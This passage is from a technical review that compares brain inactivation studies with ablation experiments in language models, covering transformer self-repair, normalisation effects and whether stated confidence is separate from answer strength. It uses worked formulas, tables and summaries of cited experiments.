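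The extent of the silencing matters because a small surviving part of an area can sometimes support the behaviour. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) reviews a century of conflicting results from auditory cortex. Researchers have often blamed damage to the primary auditory cortex when an animal has trouble locating sounds. One team found that cooling that area or a neighbouring one alone did not produce the full deficit, but cooling both together did. Silencing a larger region makes it harder to tell which part mattered, so it is still worth silencing each area separately.

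Experimenters should plan in advance to analyze the first trials after silencing separately, because these trials come before most of the slow compensation. Where the method allows, they can also switch the silencing on for random trials and vary how long it lasts. Slonina and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers during inactivation may teach an animal another way to do the task. Rewarding those trials at random avoids this, but an animal that notices the difference may change its strategy.

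Even a complete and well-timed inactivation can fail to impair performance if the task has an easy alternative solution. Animals without auditory cortex do badly at judging whether a tone is sweeping up or down when both sweeps cover the same frequencies. If the sweeps only partly overlap, the deficit is mild, because the first or last frequency is enough to identify the direction. Similarly, if a language model could tell from the wording of some questions whether to abstain, removing its confidence signal might change its behavior on those questions very little, even if it relied on that signal whenever the wording gave no clue.

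## How far transformer self-repair resembles neural compensation

Animals can learn to compensate for silenced tissue over hundreds of trials, which a transformer with fixed weights cannot do. But removing a component that looks important often does little harm, because later components change their output and make up part of the loss. This self-repair produces the same misleading null results as compensation in animals, though it works quite differently, and one of its causes is a particular problem for studies of confidence.

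### Measuring self-repair

Before a transformer computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much one component adds to the correct token's logit while everything else keeps its original value. This is the component's direct effect (DE). Its total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the component and let the rest of the network respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

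$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

In their example, an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes that contribution, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing else changed, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the removed contribution.

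### Backup heads and reduced erasure

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the direct and total effects of individual layers in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as a baseball player's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one layer's output at a time with outputs recorded on other prompts. Ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it. The researchers therefore expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, but they found that total effects were smaller for most layers and prompts.

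In the middle layers, downstream changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from other attention layers. For example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs. These normally lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less after the ablation.

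Suppose an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3*x* and the formula counts 0.7*x* of repair. But the early component's net effect on the logit was only 0.3*x*, so the ablation measured it correctly. If a backup head takes over instead, the intact model did depend on the ablated head, and the small loss understates that head's importance. An experimenter can't tell from the size of the loss alone which of these two mechanisms was responsible.

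Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed partial self-repair, but the amount was very noisy. For the same head, repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. A few neurons accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most often restored at least 10% of a head's effect, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible for repair varied a lot from one piece of text to another.

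The backup heads are easiest to see in the task where GPT-2 small picks the name that isn't repeated. Three heads normally copy that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight known backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the preference by a further 0.57. That is about half of what the backups had added, perhaps because other components adjusted in turn.

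Gong and colleagues found backup heads by measuring how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the three main heads were removed. Ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model, in which a backup can appear almost irrelevant, did so 67% of the time.

### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair on the same naming task into three parts:

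$$H=D-R-B-N$$

*D* is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and *H* is the harm that remains at the output. *R* is the reduction in suppression by heads that normally lower the logit of the predicted name, *B* is the net change in all the other components, and *N* is the effect of the final layer normalisation. Ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from other components (*B*), 0.32 from reduced suppression (*R*), and about 0.14 from normalisation (*N*).

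They then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, at the same initial loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model recovered 0.55 logits, ending slightly above its original level, while the largest was still down by about 0.38. The suppressing heads had been subtracting about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had much more suppression to release. The other attention heads also compensated for much less of the loss in the larger models.

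A second model family, OPT, showed the same trend. The task is narrow, but the result is a reason not to assume that self-repair explains a weak ablation effect in a large model such as Gemma 3 27B. Researchers can measure the repair, and it may be small.

### Does the network react to damage?

The name "self-repair" suggests that the model notices a fault and responds to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing of the kind happens. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various values between their natural activity on the two statements and measured how much 81 later units supported the correct verdict. (The units included single neurons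 and directions written by attention heads.) For a unit *r*, they found a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here *λ* is 1 when the core has its natural value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. The constant own*ᵣ* is the support that doesn't depend on the core. If the slope *γᵣ* is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which opposes the core even in the intact model. Weakening the core reduces this opposition, which an experimenter sees as repair.

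If a unit instead switched on when it detected a loss, its curve would stay flat until the core had weakened past some point and then rise. Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* predicted the results at two other values fairly well (*R*² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). The alignment between the core's output weights and a unit's input weights, measured before any ablation, also roughly predicted how steep the unit's slope would be.

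This is good evidence against an emergency response in these units, but weaker evidence about self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues studied units chosen because they promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", on one task and at one token. The extra test points lay between the fitted ones, so a gently curved relationship would also have passed the test.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues also suggests that backup heads don't respond to damage in general. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the three name-copying heads. A general damage detector should have activated the same backups whichever set was removed. Instead, the ranking that had identified the backups so well did slightly worse than chance. Rushing and Nanda offer a simpler explanation of what activates the backups. When they gave the backup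 heads the input that the main heads normally receive, the backups copied the name too. Both groups seem to respond to the same cue, but in the intact model the main heads have usually copied the name already.

Ahmad and colleagues found that setting a core neuron to zero, or to its average, amounted to a different *λ* for each pair of statements, sometimes well outside the natural range. Similarly, setting a confidence direction to zero may give the model a signal that means high confidence on one question and low confidence on another, rather than removing the signal.

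### Comparison with the brain

| | Self-repair in a transformer | Compensation in animals |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Within the same run | Within a trial, or over many trials and sessions |
| What can change | Activity only | Activity, connections and strategy |
| Role of feedback | None | Rewards may drive some of it |
| What remains afterwards | Nothing | The next session may start with a smaller deficit |

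When part of a transformer is ablated, later components receive different input but apply the same function to it. In an animal, compensation over trials probably changes the function itself, meaning how the rest of the brain reads the signals it still gets. Experimenters can therefore learn something by analyzing the first trials separately, before compensation develops. This doesn't help with a transformer, because repeated runs with the ablation in place don't change how its components process their input.

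Transformer self-repair and neural compensation may also differ in how they respond to extra activity. A counterweight with a fixed slope should oppose its input more strongly as that input grows, so it should weaken the effect of steering as well as ablation. Ahmad and colleagues never raised the core above its natural value, but Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added three times its own output to its input. In the monkeys, the effect of silencing MT faded during a session but the effect of stimulating it did not, a pattern that a fixed counterweight would not produce.

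Some effects of brain damage are closer to the transformer case because they don't have to involve learning. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes two of them. In diaschisis, damage to one region alters activity in distant regions, even ones not directly connected to it. In the Sprague effect, a second lesion partly or fully restores a behaviour that the first disrupted. This could happen if the first lesion left one region's influence unopposed and the second removed that influence.

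Fakhar and Hilgetag showed that single lesions can be misleading even when a network cannot learn. They lesioned a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders, keeping its remaining connections fixed. Removing one particular neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, barely affected the score. But cutting only the connection from that neuron back to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Presumably the neuron kept sending signals without its usual self-regulation, and these did more harm than losing its signals altogether. When the researchers tested many combinations of lesions, they found that this neuron was the most important in the network.

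### Retraining after an ablation

Ablating part of a model and then training it further is the closest match to an animal's slow recovery. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that a language model can regain concepts that researchers removed by pruning neurons. Retraining changes the weights, so a signal can move to other neurons or the model can learn another way to do the task. Neither can happen within a single run.

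Recovery in a retrained transformer resembles neural compensation only if the pruned neurons stay silent during retraining. If training can reactivate them, recovery just means that the damage was reversed, whereas the monkeys in the parietal experiments improved while their tissue was still inactive. The retraining data also matters, because training with feedback on the model's confidence rewards rebuilding a confidence signal, while training only on ordinary text may not.

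### Normalisation can look like confidence

Layer normalisation can cause apparent self-repair even when no later component compensates. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length, so shortening the stream enlarges whatever is left. This directly changes the probabilities researchers use to measure confidence, though it matters little for most other purposes.

Suppose the final residual stream has a part of length 4 that favours one answer over another, and a part of length 3 at right angles to it that has no effect on the choice. The total length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Let the gap between the two answers' logits be 2.0. With only two options, the probability of the favoured answer is

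$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{gap}}}$$

or 0.88. Removing the second part reduces the length from 5 to 4, so normalisation multiplies the gap by 5/4.

| Intervention | Length | Divisor | Logit gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Remove the second part | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Remove it but keep the old divisor | 4 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Replace it with a neutral vector of equal length | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

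The model now looks more confident, even though the second part carried no information about uncertainty and could have been the same on every question. Its answer hasn't changed, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. This result is easy to mistake for the removal of an uncertainty signal, because a change in confidence without a change in accuracy is also what one would hope to see after altering a real confidence signal.

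Rushing and Nanda give the general formula for a change to the final residual stream. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

A small change in the residual stream's length can matter when the logit is large. If the correct token's logit is 15 and ablating the head that contributed 0.5 shortens the stream by 2%, normalisation adds about 0.31 to the logit and the lost contribution subtracts about 0.51. The logit falls by a net 0.2, so all 0.3 of the "repair" in the example could occur without any later component responding.

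How much normalisation contributes to self-repair varies a lot. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. Some of their units switched from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it, which rescaling alone cannot cause. In GPT-2 XL, normalisation added to the harm once Gupta and colleagues had ablated more than about 140 heads. Researchers therefore need to measure its contribution in each experiment.

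The simplest control is to repeat the ablation with the original divisor. When Gong and colleagues did this, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance and stood out more clearly from the other heads. Another control is to preserve the length. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies this idea to a vision model, comparing each ablation with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. It finds that compensation depends on the block's content. Mean ablation often helps too, because it changes the length less than zeroing does.

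If an effect disappears when the normalisation divisor is fixed, it came through normalisation. But it may still be part of how the model expresses confidence, since some models have neurons that regulate confidence this way. Comparing the ablation with random changes of the same length is more informative here. If the random changes raise confidence just as much, there is no reason to think the ablated direction was special.

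Normalisation probably doesn't explain the existing results on Gemma. In the abstention experiment, the model always gave its most probable option, so rescaling the final logits could not have changed whether it abstained. In Kumaran and colleagues' study of stated confidence, steering towards high confidence reduced the length of the newline's state by 4% or 9%, depending on the strength, and steering towards low confidence increased it by 4% or 10%. These changes could have affected the ratings through normalisation, but similar changes at the next token had no effect. Mean ablation also disrupted the ratings, though it changed the newline's length by only 0.5%.

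The same measurements weaken the researchers' claim that all their edits stayed within the natural range. The lengths stayed within it, but the directions fell outside it at the higher steering strength. The steered newline states had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.998. This doesn't affect the ablation or swap results.

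### Redundant routes for stated confidence

An ablation can also have little effect because the model already had the same information elsewhere, so no component needs to change what it does. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example from ten transformers trained to sort. Removing components from a chosen group one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing the whole group reduced it by 43.8. In one network, the separate ablations did not reduce accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

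The null results in Kumaran and colleagues' study look more like this than like self-repair. They concern information stored at different tokens, to which the usual measure of self-repair doesn't apply. The newline after the answer influences the rating only when later tokens attend to it, so it has no direct effect on the rating.

With the long prompt, information from the newline could reach the final colon through the instructions between them, which would explain why blocking the direct route had no effect. Such a block also misses any information that had already reached the colon in an earlier layer.

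In another test, Kumaran and colleagues stopped every later token from attending to any part of the answer, and 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to the answer, 40% changed. The newline evidently passes on much of what the rating depends on, but other tokens seem to carry some of it too.

In the reasoning model Magistral Small, restoring the newline changed the ratings but ablating it did not, probably because the model had few other sources of information about its confidence in the restoration experiment. The researchers had corrupted the question, the answer and all the reasoning in between before restoring the newline, whereas they left that text intact in the ablation experiment. Probes could read the model's confidence increasingly well as the reasoning went on, and by its last token about as well as at the newline.

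Redundancy doesn't fully explain the swap results. The reasoning was intact there too, but a newline state from another question still moved the ratings, mainly upwards. Perhaps the model can do without an uninformative newline, but its ratings shift when the newline carries a definite, wrong signal. The probes also don't show that Magistral uses the confidence information they find in its reasoning. Researchers could test this by ablating the newline together with the last part of the reasoning, and comparing the result with ablating the newline and an equally long stretch from the beginning, where probes find much less.

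## Whether confidence is separate from the strength of the answer

An intervention on confidence supports different conclusions depending on how confidence relates to the answer. If confidence is just the strength of the evidence behind an answer, changing that evidence should also change some answers. An intervention that lowers reported confidence without changing any answers must then have acted downstream of the evidence, on the report. If the system evaluates its answer separately, the same result could mean that the intervention changed confidence itself.

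### One signal or two

On a first-order account, a single internal signal produces both the choice and the confidence, as in the model that Fetsch and colleagues fitted to their stimulated monkeys. The choice *a* and the confidence *c* both come from the evidence *x*, which is negative for left and positive for right:

$$a=\operatorname{sign}(x),\qquad c=P(a\text{ is correct}\mid x)$$

The best-known support for a first-order account comes from Kiani and Shadlen. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes how they recorded from the parietal area LIP while monkeys did the moving-dot task with a sure bet. The neurons that represented the monkey's choice also carried its confidence in that choice, as the account predicts, although recordings can't show that the monkey used the signal.

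Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose a second-order account, in which the system judges its own behaviour much as it might judge someone else's. Confidence depends on another signal, *y*, which is correlated with *x* but has some noise of its own, and on the choice:

$$c=P(a\text{ is correct}\mid y,a)$$

The choice matters because *y* lacks some of the information in *x*, and knowing the choice recovers some of it. If *x* and *y* always agree, the two accounts make the same predictions, so the difference between them is a matter of degree.

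Fleming and Daw also consider a post-decisional model, which has only one stream of evidence but lets it keep arriving after the choice. They compare what each model can explain:

| Finding | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence raises confidence after correct choices and lowers it after errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The system detects its own errors | No | Yes | Yes |
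| The choice itself affects confidence | No | No | Yes |

The accounts differ most clearly when an intervention changes the choice. Suppose the dots drift left, but a current pushes *x* so far to the right that the monkey answers "right". On a first-order account, a stronger push makes the monkey more confident in its wrong answer. On a second-order account, if the current doesn't also change *y*, the monkey should have low confidence and may notice its mistake. Stimulating MT shifted choices and confidence together, as a first-order account predicts. But MT supplies motion evidence to much of the brain, so the current may have changed both *x* and *y*.

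A change in confidence without a change in choice is much less decisive. Even a first-order system has to turn *x* into a bet or a waiting time, and damage to that step would impair the confidence report without affecting the choice.

Confidence can also rise on its own in a system that never evaluates its choice. In *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) built a model in which one unit adds up the evidence for left and another the evidence for right. The choice depends on the difference between the two totals, while confidence depends only on the total for the chosen side. If the totals are 6 for left and 4 for right, adding 3 to both leaves the difference at 2 but raises the left total to 9, so confidence rises. The model fitted several published experiments in which confidence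 and accuracy had diverged, and it fitted them better than a version that based confidence on the difference.

### Opting out with the pulvinar silenced

In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura and colleagues (2013) studied the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus, deep in the brain. Their monkeys could either sort a visual display into a category or take a sure bet. Silencing the pulvinar made the monkeys take the sure bet more often, but they categorised the displays as accurately as before. The increase appeared only for targets on the side of space opposite the silenced tissue.

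In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) object that the monkeys may have become less attentive or less willing to take risks, either of which would increase opting out. The task can't easily exclude this because no trial yields both a categorisation and an opt-out. The one-sided effect is evidence against a general loss of motivation or appetite for risk, which should have affected both sides of space.

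The one-sided effect does less to address the concern about attention. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* reports a later experiment in which two monkeys judged colours with the pulvinar silenced on one side. Their ability to tell the colours apart (*d′*) was largely unaffected, but they became less inclined to select targets on the side opposite the silenced pulvinar, especially when two stimuli competed. A monkey with that bias might choose a guaranteed reward over a decision about a target on that side, however confident it was.

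### Waiting for a reward

Waiting time avoids the main weakness of opting out because every trial includes a choice. Lak and colleagues trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go to the left or right port, depending on which odour dominated. Rats that chose correctly received water after 0.5 to 8 seconds, except on 10–15% of correct trials, when the researchers withheld it to measure how long the rats would wait.

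They also worked out how long an ideal rat should wait:

$$t^{*}=\tau\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

*C* is the rat's confidence, *τ* (1.5 seconds) sets how soon rewards tend to arrive, and *κ* is the rate of reward the rat could expect if it gave up and started a new trial. If *κ* were 0.2 rewards per second, a rat that was 90% sure should wait about 4.6 seconds, and one that was 60% sure should wait about 1.9 seconds. As predicted, when the odours were easier to tell apart, the ten rats waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors.

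The researchers then injected muscimol into the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in predicting rewards. In the four rats with well-placed injections, neither accuracy nor the average wait changed significantly. But the rats waited less after correct choices and longer after errors, so wait time was a weaker indicator of whether a choice was correct.

Impatience or low motivation would have made the rats leave early on every kind of trial. The longer waits after errors and the unchanged movement times are evidence against this explanation, although the average wait did change in one of the four rats. In three other rats, injections that missed the target to the side had no effect. In another two, the drug also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and accuracy fell. Because the drug affected both areas in those two rats, their results can't complete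 a double dissociation.

Besides patience, a broader loss of reward prediction could also explain the result. If a rat could no longer predict the reward on a particular trial, for any reason, and fell back on its average expectation, it would wait too briefly after correct choices and too long after errors, while its average wait stayed about the same. In this task, expected reward varies from trial to trial almost entirely because of confidence, so the experiment can't separate a loss of confidence from this broader loss.

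The result also doesn't favour a second-order account. The formula calculates *C* from the same noisy percept that determines the choice, so it is a first-order model, and it fitted the rats' behaviour well. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together and then relays the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would then leave choices intact under either account.

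### Separating confidence from patience

*Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues, 2019) comes close to comparing confidence directly with patience. Rats judged whether a noisy striped pattern was horizontal or vertical, then waited for a reward that came on 70% of correct trials. The researchers used engineered receptors to silence either the anterior cingulate cortex, in the frontal lobe, or the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals learn about rewards.

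They measured how well the waits tracked accuracy with meta-*d′*. This is the *d′* that would account for how well the waits separate correct choices from errors if the rat lost no information between choosing and waiting. Dividing it by the actual *d′* gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the waits reflect all the information behind the choice, and a lower ratio means some was lost.

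| | Control | Amygdala silenced | Cingulate silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average wait | – | −4.6 s | +3.5 s |
| Extra wait per step of signal strength | 1.9 s | 1.6 s | −0.3 s (not significant) |
| Change in metacognitive efficiency | – | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.24 |

Silencing the amygdala made the rats give up sooner, as one would expect if they had lost patience, but they still waited longer for clearer patterns. Silencing the cingulate cortex increased the average wait, but how long the rats waited no longer depended on how clear the pattern was. Neither intervention significantly changed *d′* or reaction time.

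A rat that has only become more patient should still wait longer when it is more confident, unless its waits have reached an upper limit. Typical waits were far below the 40-second maximum, and for the clearest patterns at high contrast they fell below the control level, so they had not reached a limit. The drug had no such effect in rats that had received a virus without the engineered receptor. Rats tested without any injection behaved like those given an injection without the drug.

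The separation was imperfect. With the cingulate silenced, the rats still waited somewhat longer after correct choices when the pattern was clearer. In control sessions, they also waited longer after errors when the pattern was clearer, whereas Lak and colleagues' formula predicts shorter waits. A rat that waited longer whenever it could see the stripes well would show this increase, so silencing the cingulate may partly have removed a response to visibility. The fall in metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well the waits tracked accuracy, is better evidence about confidence.

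This experiment therefore separates confidence from patience better than the others do. It does not show a double dissociation between confidence and choice, because neither intervention impaired the choice.

### Improving one ability at a time

An experiment on people comes closer. In *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks* (Di Luzio, Tarasi and colleagues, 2022), 51 participants judged moving dots and rated their confidence before and after receiving pairs of magnetic pulses through the skull. The pulses were timed to strengthen connections between two visual areas or between a parietal area and early visual cortex.

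Strengthening the connection from the motion area lowered the amount of motion people needed by 1.85 percentage points but did not change metacognitive efficiency. Strengthening the parietal connection raised efficiency by 0.46 but did not significantly change sensitivity to motion. A third group received pulses to the parietal and visual areas at the same time, and neither measure changed.

Di Luzio and colleagues argue that a shared signal cannot explain the first result, because sharper perception should also have improved the confidence judgments. But here they defined efficiency as meta-*d′* minus *d′*, which removes the effect of sensitivity. A cleaner shared signal would raise both measures and leave their difference roughly unchanged, so a first-order account predicts this result.

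The parietal result shows that confidence ratings can become more accurate when perception doesn't, although the evidence is modest, since the overall comparison of efficiency among the three groups only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046). Di Luzio and colleagues suggest that the treatment may have reduced the noise added while people turned their evidence into a rating, which wouldn't require a second evaluation.

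### Interventions just before the answer

The natural first-order account of a language model's stated confidence is that it reads out the token probabilities that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by intervening at the colon immediately before the answer. The final-layer state there determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, so the colon is an obvious place to look for any record of how strongly the model preferred that answer.

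Steering the colon's state, restoring it after corruption, or replacing it with an average had almost no effect on Gemma's ratings. The same interventions at the newline after the answer changed the ratings on the same trials. A probe on the colon's state explained about 20% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 75% at the newline.

This is good evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which the model stores the strength of its preference before answering and reads it back later, though Gemma could have recomputed that strength while reading the answer. Steering also failed at the answer's first token and succeeded at its last, as expected if the model judges an answer only after reading most of it. But that judgement could still draw on the same knowledge that produced the answer.

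The answer's text was also already in the prompt, so intervening at the colon could not change it. In the animal experiments, choices could have changed when confidence reports did, so it was informative that they didn't.

### The comparison with token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues also asked how much of the stated confidence token probabilities could explain. They summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways: the average, minimum, maximum, variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the newline's state, at its best layer, explained a further 38%:

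$$R^2_{\text{unique}}=R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{token probabilities}}\approx0.48-0.10=0.38$$

The probabilities came from the run in which Gemma first answered, and the ratings came from a later run. Using different runs doesn't explain the weak relation, because the average log-probability explained even less of the variation in Gemma's first-run ratings (4.9%, compared with 8.4% for the later run).

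The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their result shows that the ratings are not a simple linear readout of the six summaries of token probabilities. But token probabilities are a poor measure of the strength of evidence, so the result doesn't show that the model evaluates its answer a second time.

Suppose the model's evidence for an answer is *e*. The token probabilities reflect *e* plus an effect of wording, *w*, since the model may divide its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy". The stated confidence reflects *e* plus a reporting habit, *b*, such as rating answers about sport too highly. If *e*, *w* and *b* are independent, the token probabilities explain this share of the variance in stated confidence:

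$$R^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)^2}{\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Var}(b)\bigr]\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(e)+\operatorname{Var}(w)\bigr]}$$

With variances of 1 for *e*, 1 for *b* and 4 for *w*, the result is 1/(2 × 5), or 10%. A probe that read both *e* and *b* would explain all of the variance, even though this imaginary model never evaluates its answer.

One result in the study hints that something like this happens. The probe at the colon explained about 20% of the variation, twice as much as the six summaries, though the researchers fitted the two regressions differently. The model had not yet read any answer at that point, so the difference cannot come from evaluating one. It may reflect the question's difficulty or topic, or evidence missing from the summaries.

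A second evaluation should also add information about whether the answer is right. In Gemma, the average log-probability separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 vs. 0.71). Some of the extra variance in the ratings is therefore probably habit or noise. The ratings could still contain useful information that token probabilities lack. A direct test would check whether adding the ratings to those probabilities improves predictions of correctness.

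### Error detection as evidence

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a purely first-order system could not detect its own errors. This is reasonable for a choice between two options, where the evidence always favours the chosen option and confidence never falls below 50%. But on an open trivia question, a model's best answer might have only a 20% chance of being right, and a first-order system could sensibly label it wrong. Gemma's ability to reject some of its own trivia answers therefore doesn't rule out a first-order system. A post-decisional model could also explain this ability, since Gemma processes the answer further after producing it.

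Of the models Fleming and Daw compare, only the second-order model allows the choice itself to affect confidence. Kumaran and colleagues cite related work in which choosing an answer inflated a language model's confidence in it. This is stronger evidence for a second-order model than error detection is, although a general tendency to agree with text labelled as the language model's own could also produce this bias.

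### Where uncertainty is readable

Two studies from late 2026 help show how much of this internal information the output already contains. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish four places to measure uncertainty: the updates that components write to the residual stream, the residual stream itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the possible answers. Each after the first can be computed from the one before it.

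Computing logits from the residual stream, and then probabilities from the logits, can lose information but cannot create it. For example, adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits' overall level can't be recovered from the probabilities. With enough data and flexibility, a probe on the residual stream should therefore be able to predict almost anything at least as well as the probabilities can. It is normal for such a probe to predict better, even if the model uses a single signal for both confidence and the strength of the answer.

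Liang and colleagues illustrate the loss with a small Qwen model. On a mathematics question, its sampled answers agreed on the same wrong result, which looks like certainty, while its internal state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of the same view. In the first case, the internal state contained information that the output didn't, but it could still be just a fuller record of the computation that produced the answer.

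Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, looked for uncertainty that a model could put into words. They took words expressing doubt or certainty and found the directions in the residual stream that lead towards them. Some represent general doubt, and others represent ambiguity, missing information or conflicting evidence. The researchers measured how closely the model's state matched these directions at the end of its reasoning, then multiplied the result by the average entropy (spread) of its token probabilities. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this combined score predicted errors better than established methods.

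Braun and colleagues call the entropy first-order and the verbal signal second-order. Unlike Fleming and Daw, they count uncertainty as second-order if the model can express it in words. A single signal could meet that definition if it influenced both the answer and what the model says about how sure it is. Combining two noisy measurements of the same signal can also improve predictions, so the combined score's success doesn't show that its two parts measure different things.

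Pushing a model along directions chosen because they lead to words of doubt made it hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions, so these directions can affect behaviour. But they might make the model sound doubtful without changing its estimate of whether it is right.

Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Teplica and colleagues, who found that the same model components contribute both to accurate answers and to the uncertainty that probes can read. This fits a shared signal, but shared components can still carry two signals in different directions of the residual stream.

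### The missing double dissociation

To test whether confidence is separate from the strength of the answer, researchers need two interventions on the same model and the same questions, with the answers free to change. The first would alter the evidence before the answer strongly enough to change the model's answer, while leaving its later evaluation intact. If that evaluation is separate, the model should have low confidence in a wrong answer forced on it, whereas a first-order model, whose confidence only reflects the strength of its answer, should be confident in it. The second intervention would alter the evaluation and change the model's confidence without changing its answers.

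Kumaran and colleagues' newline experiments resemble the second intervention, except that the answer was fixed. Their interventions at the colon resemble the first, but Gemma never generated an answer from the altered state, so these interventions could not show whether it would have detected that the answer was wrong.

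## Whether changing a model's confidence changes its calibration

The interventions on Gemma changed how confident the model was in its answers, or at least how confident it sounded. That doesn't show that they changed its calibration. Three claims about an uncertainty signal are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the signal changes the model's average confidence. A stronger claim is that it carries information about individual answers, so that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The strongest is that it keeps confidence matched to accuracy, so that a model that starts doing worse also becomes less confident.

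### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them it states a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right. On the other 100 it states 0.6 and gets 50 right. It is overconfident by 0.1 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10. To find its AUROC, pair each of the 130 right answers with each of the 70 wrong ones, which makes 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 80 × 50 = 4,000 of them. In another 4,100 the two are tied, and a tie counts as half:

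$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{4000+\tfrac12\cdot4100}{9100}\approx0.66$$

The table shows what happens to both measures when someone changes the stated confidence and leaves the answers alone.

| Change | Confidence in the two groups | Average | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Lower everything by 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Set everything to 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
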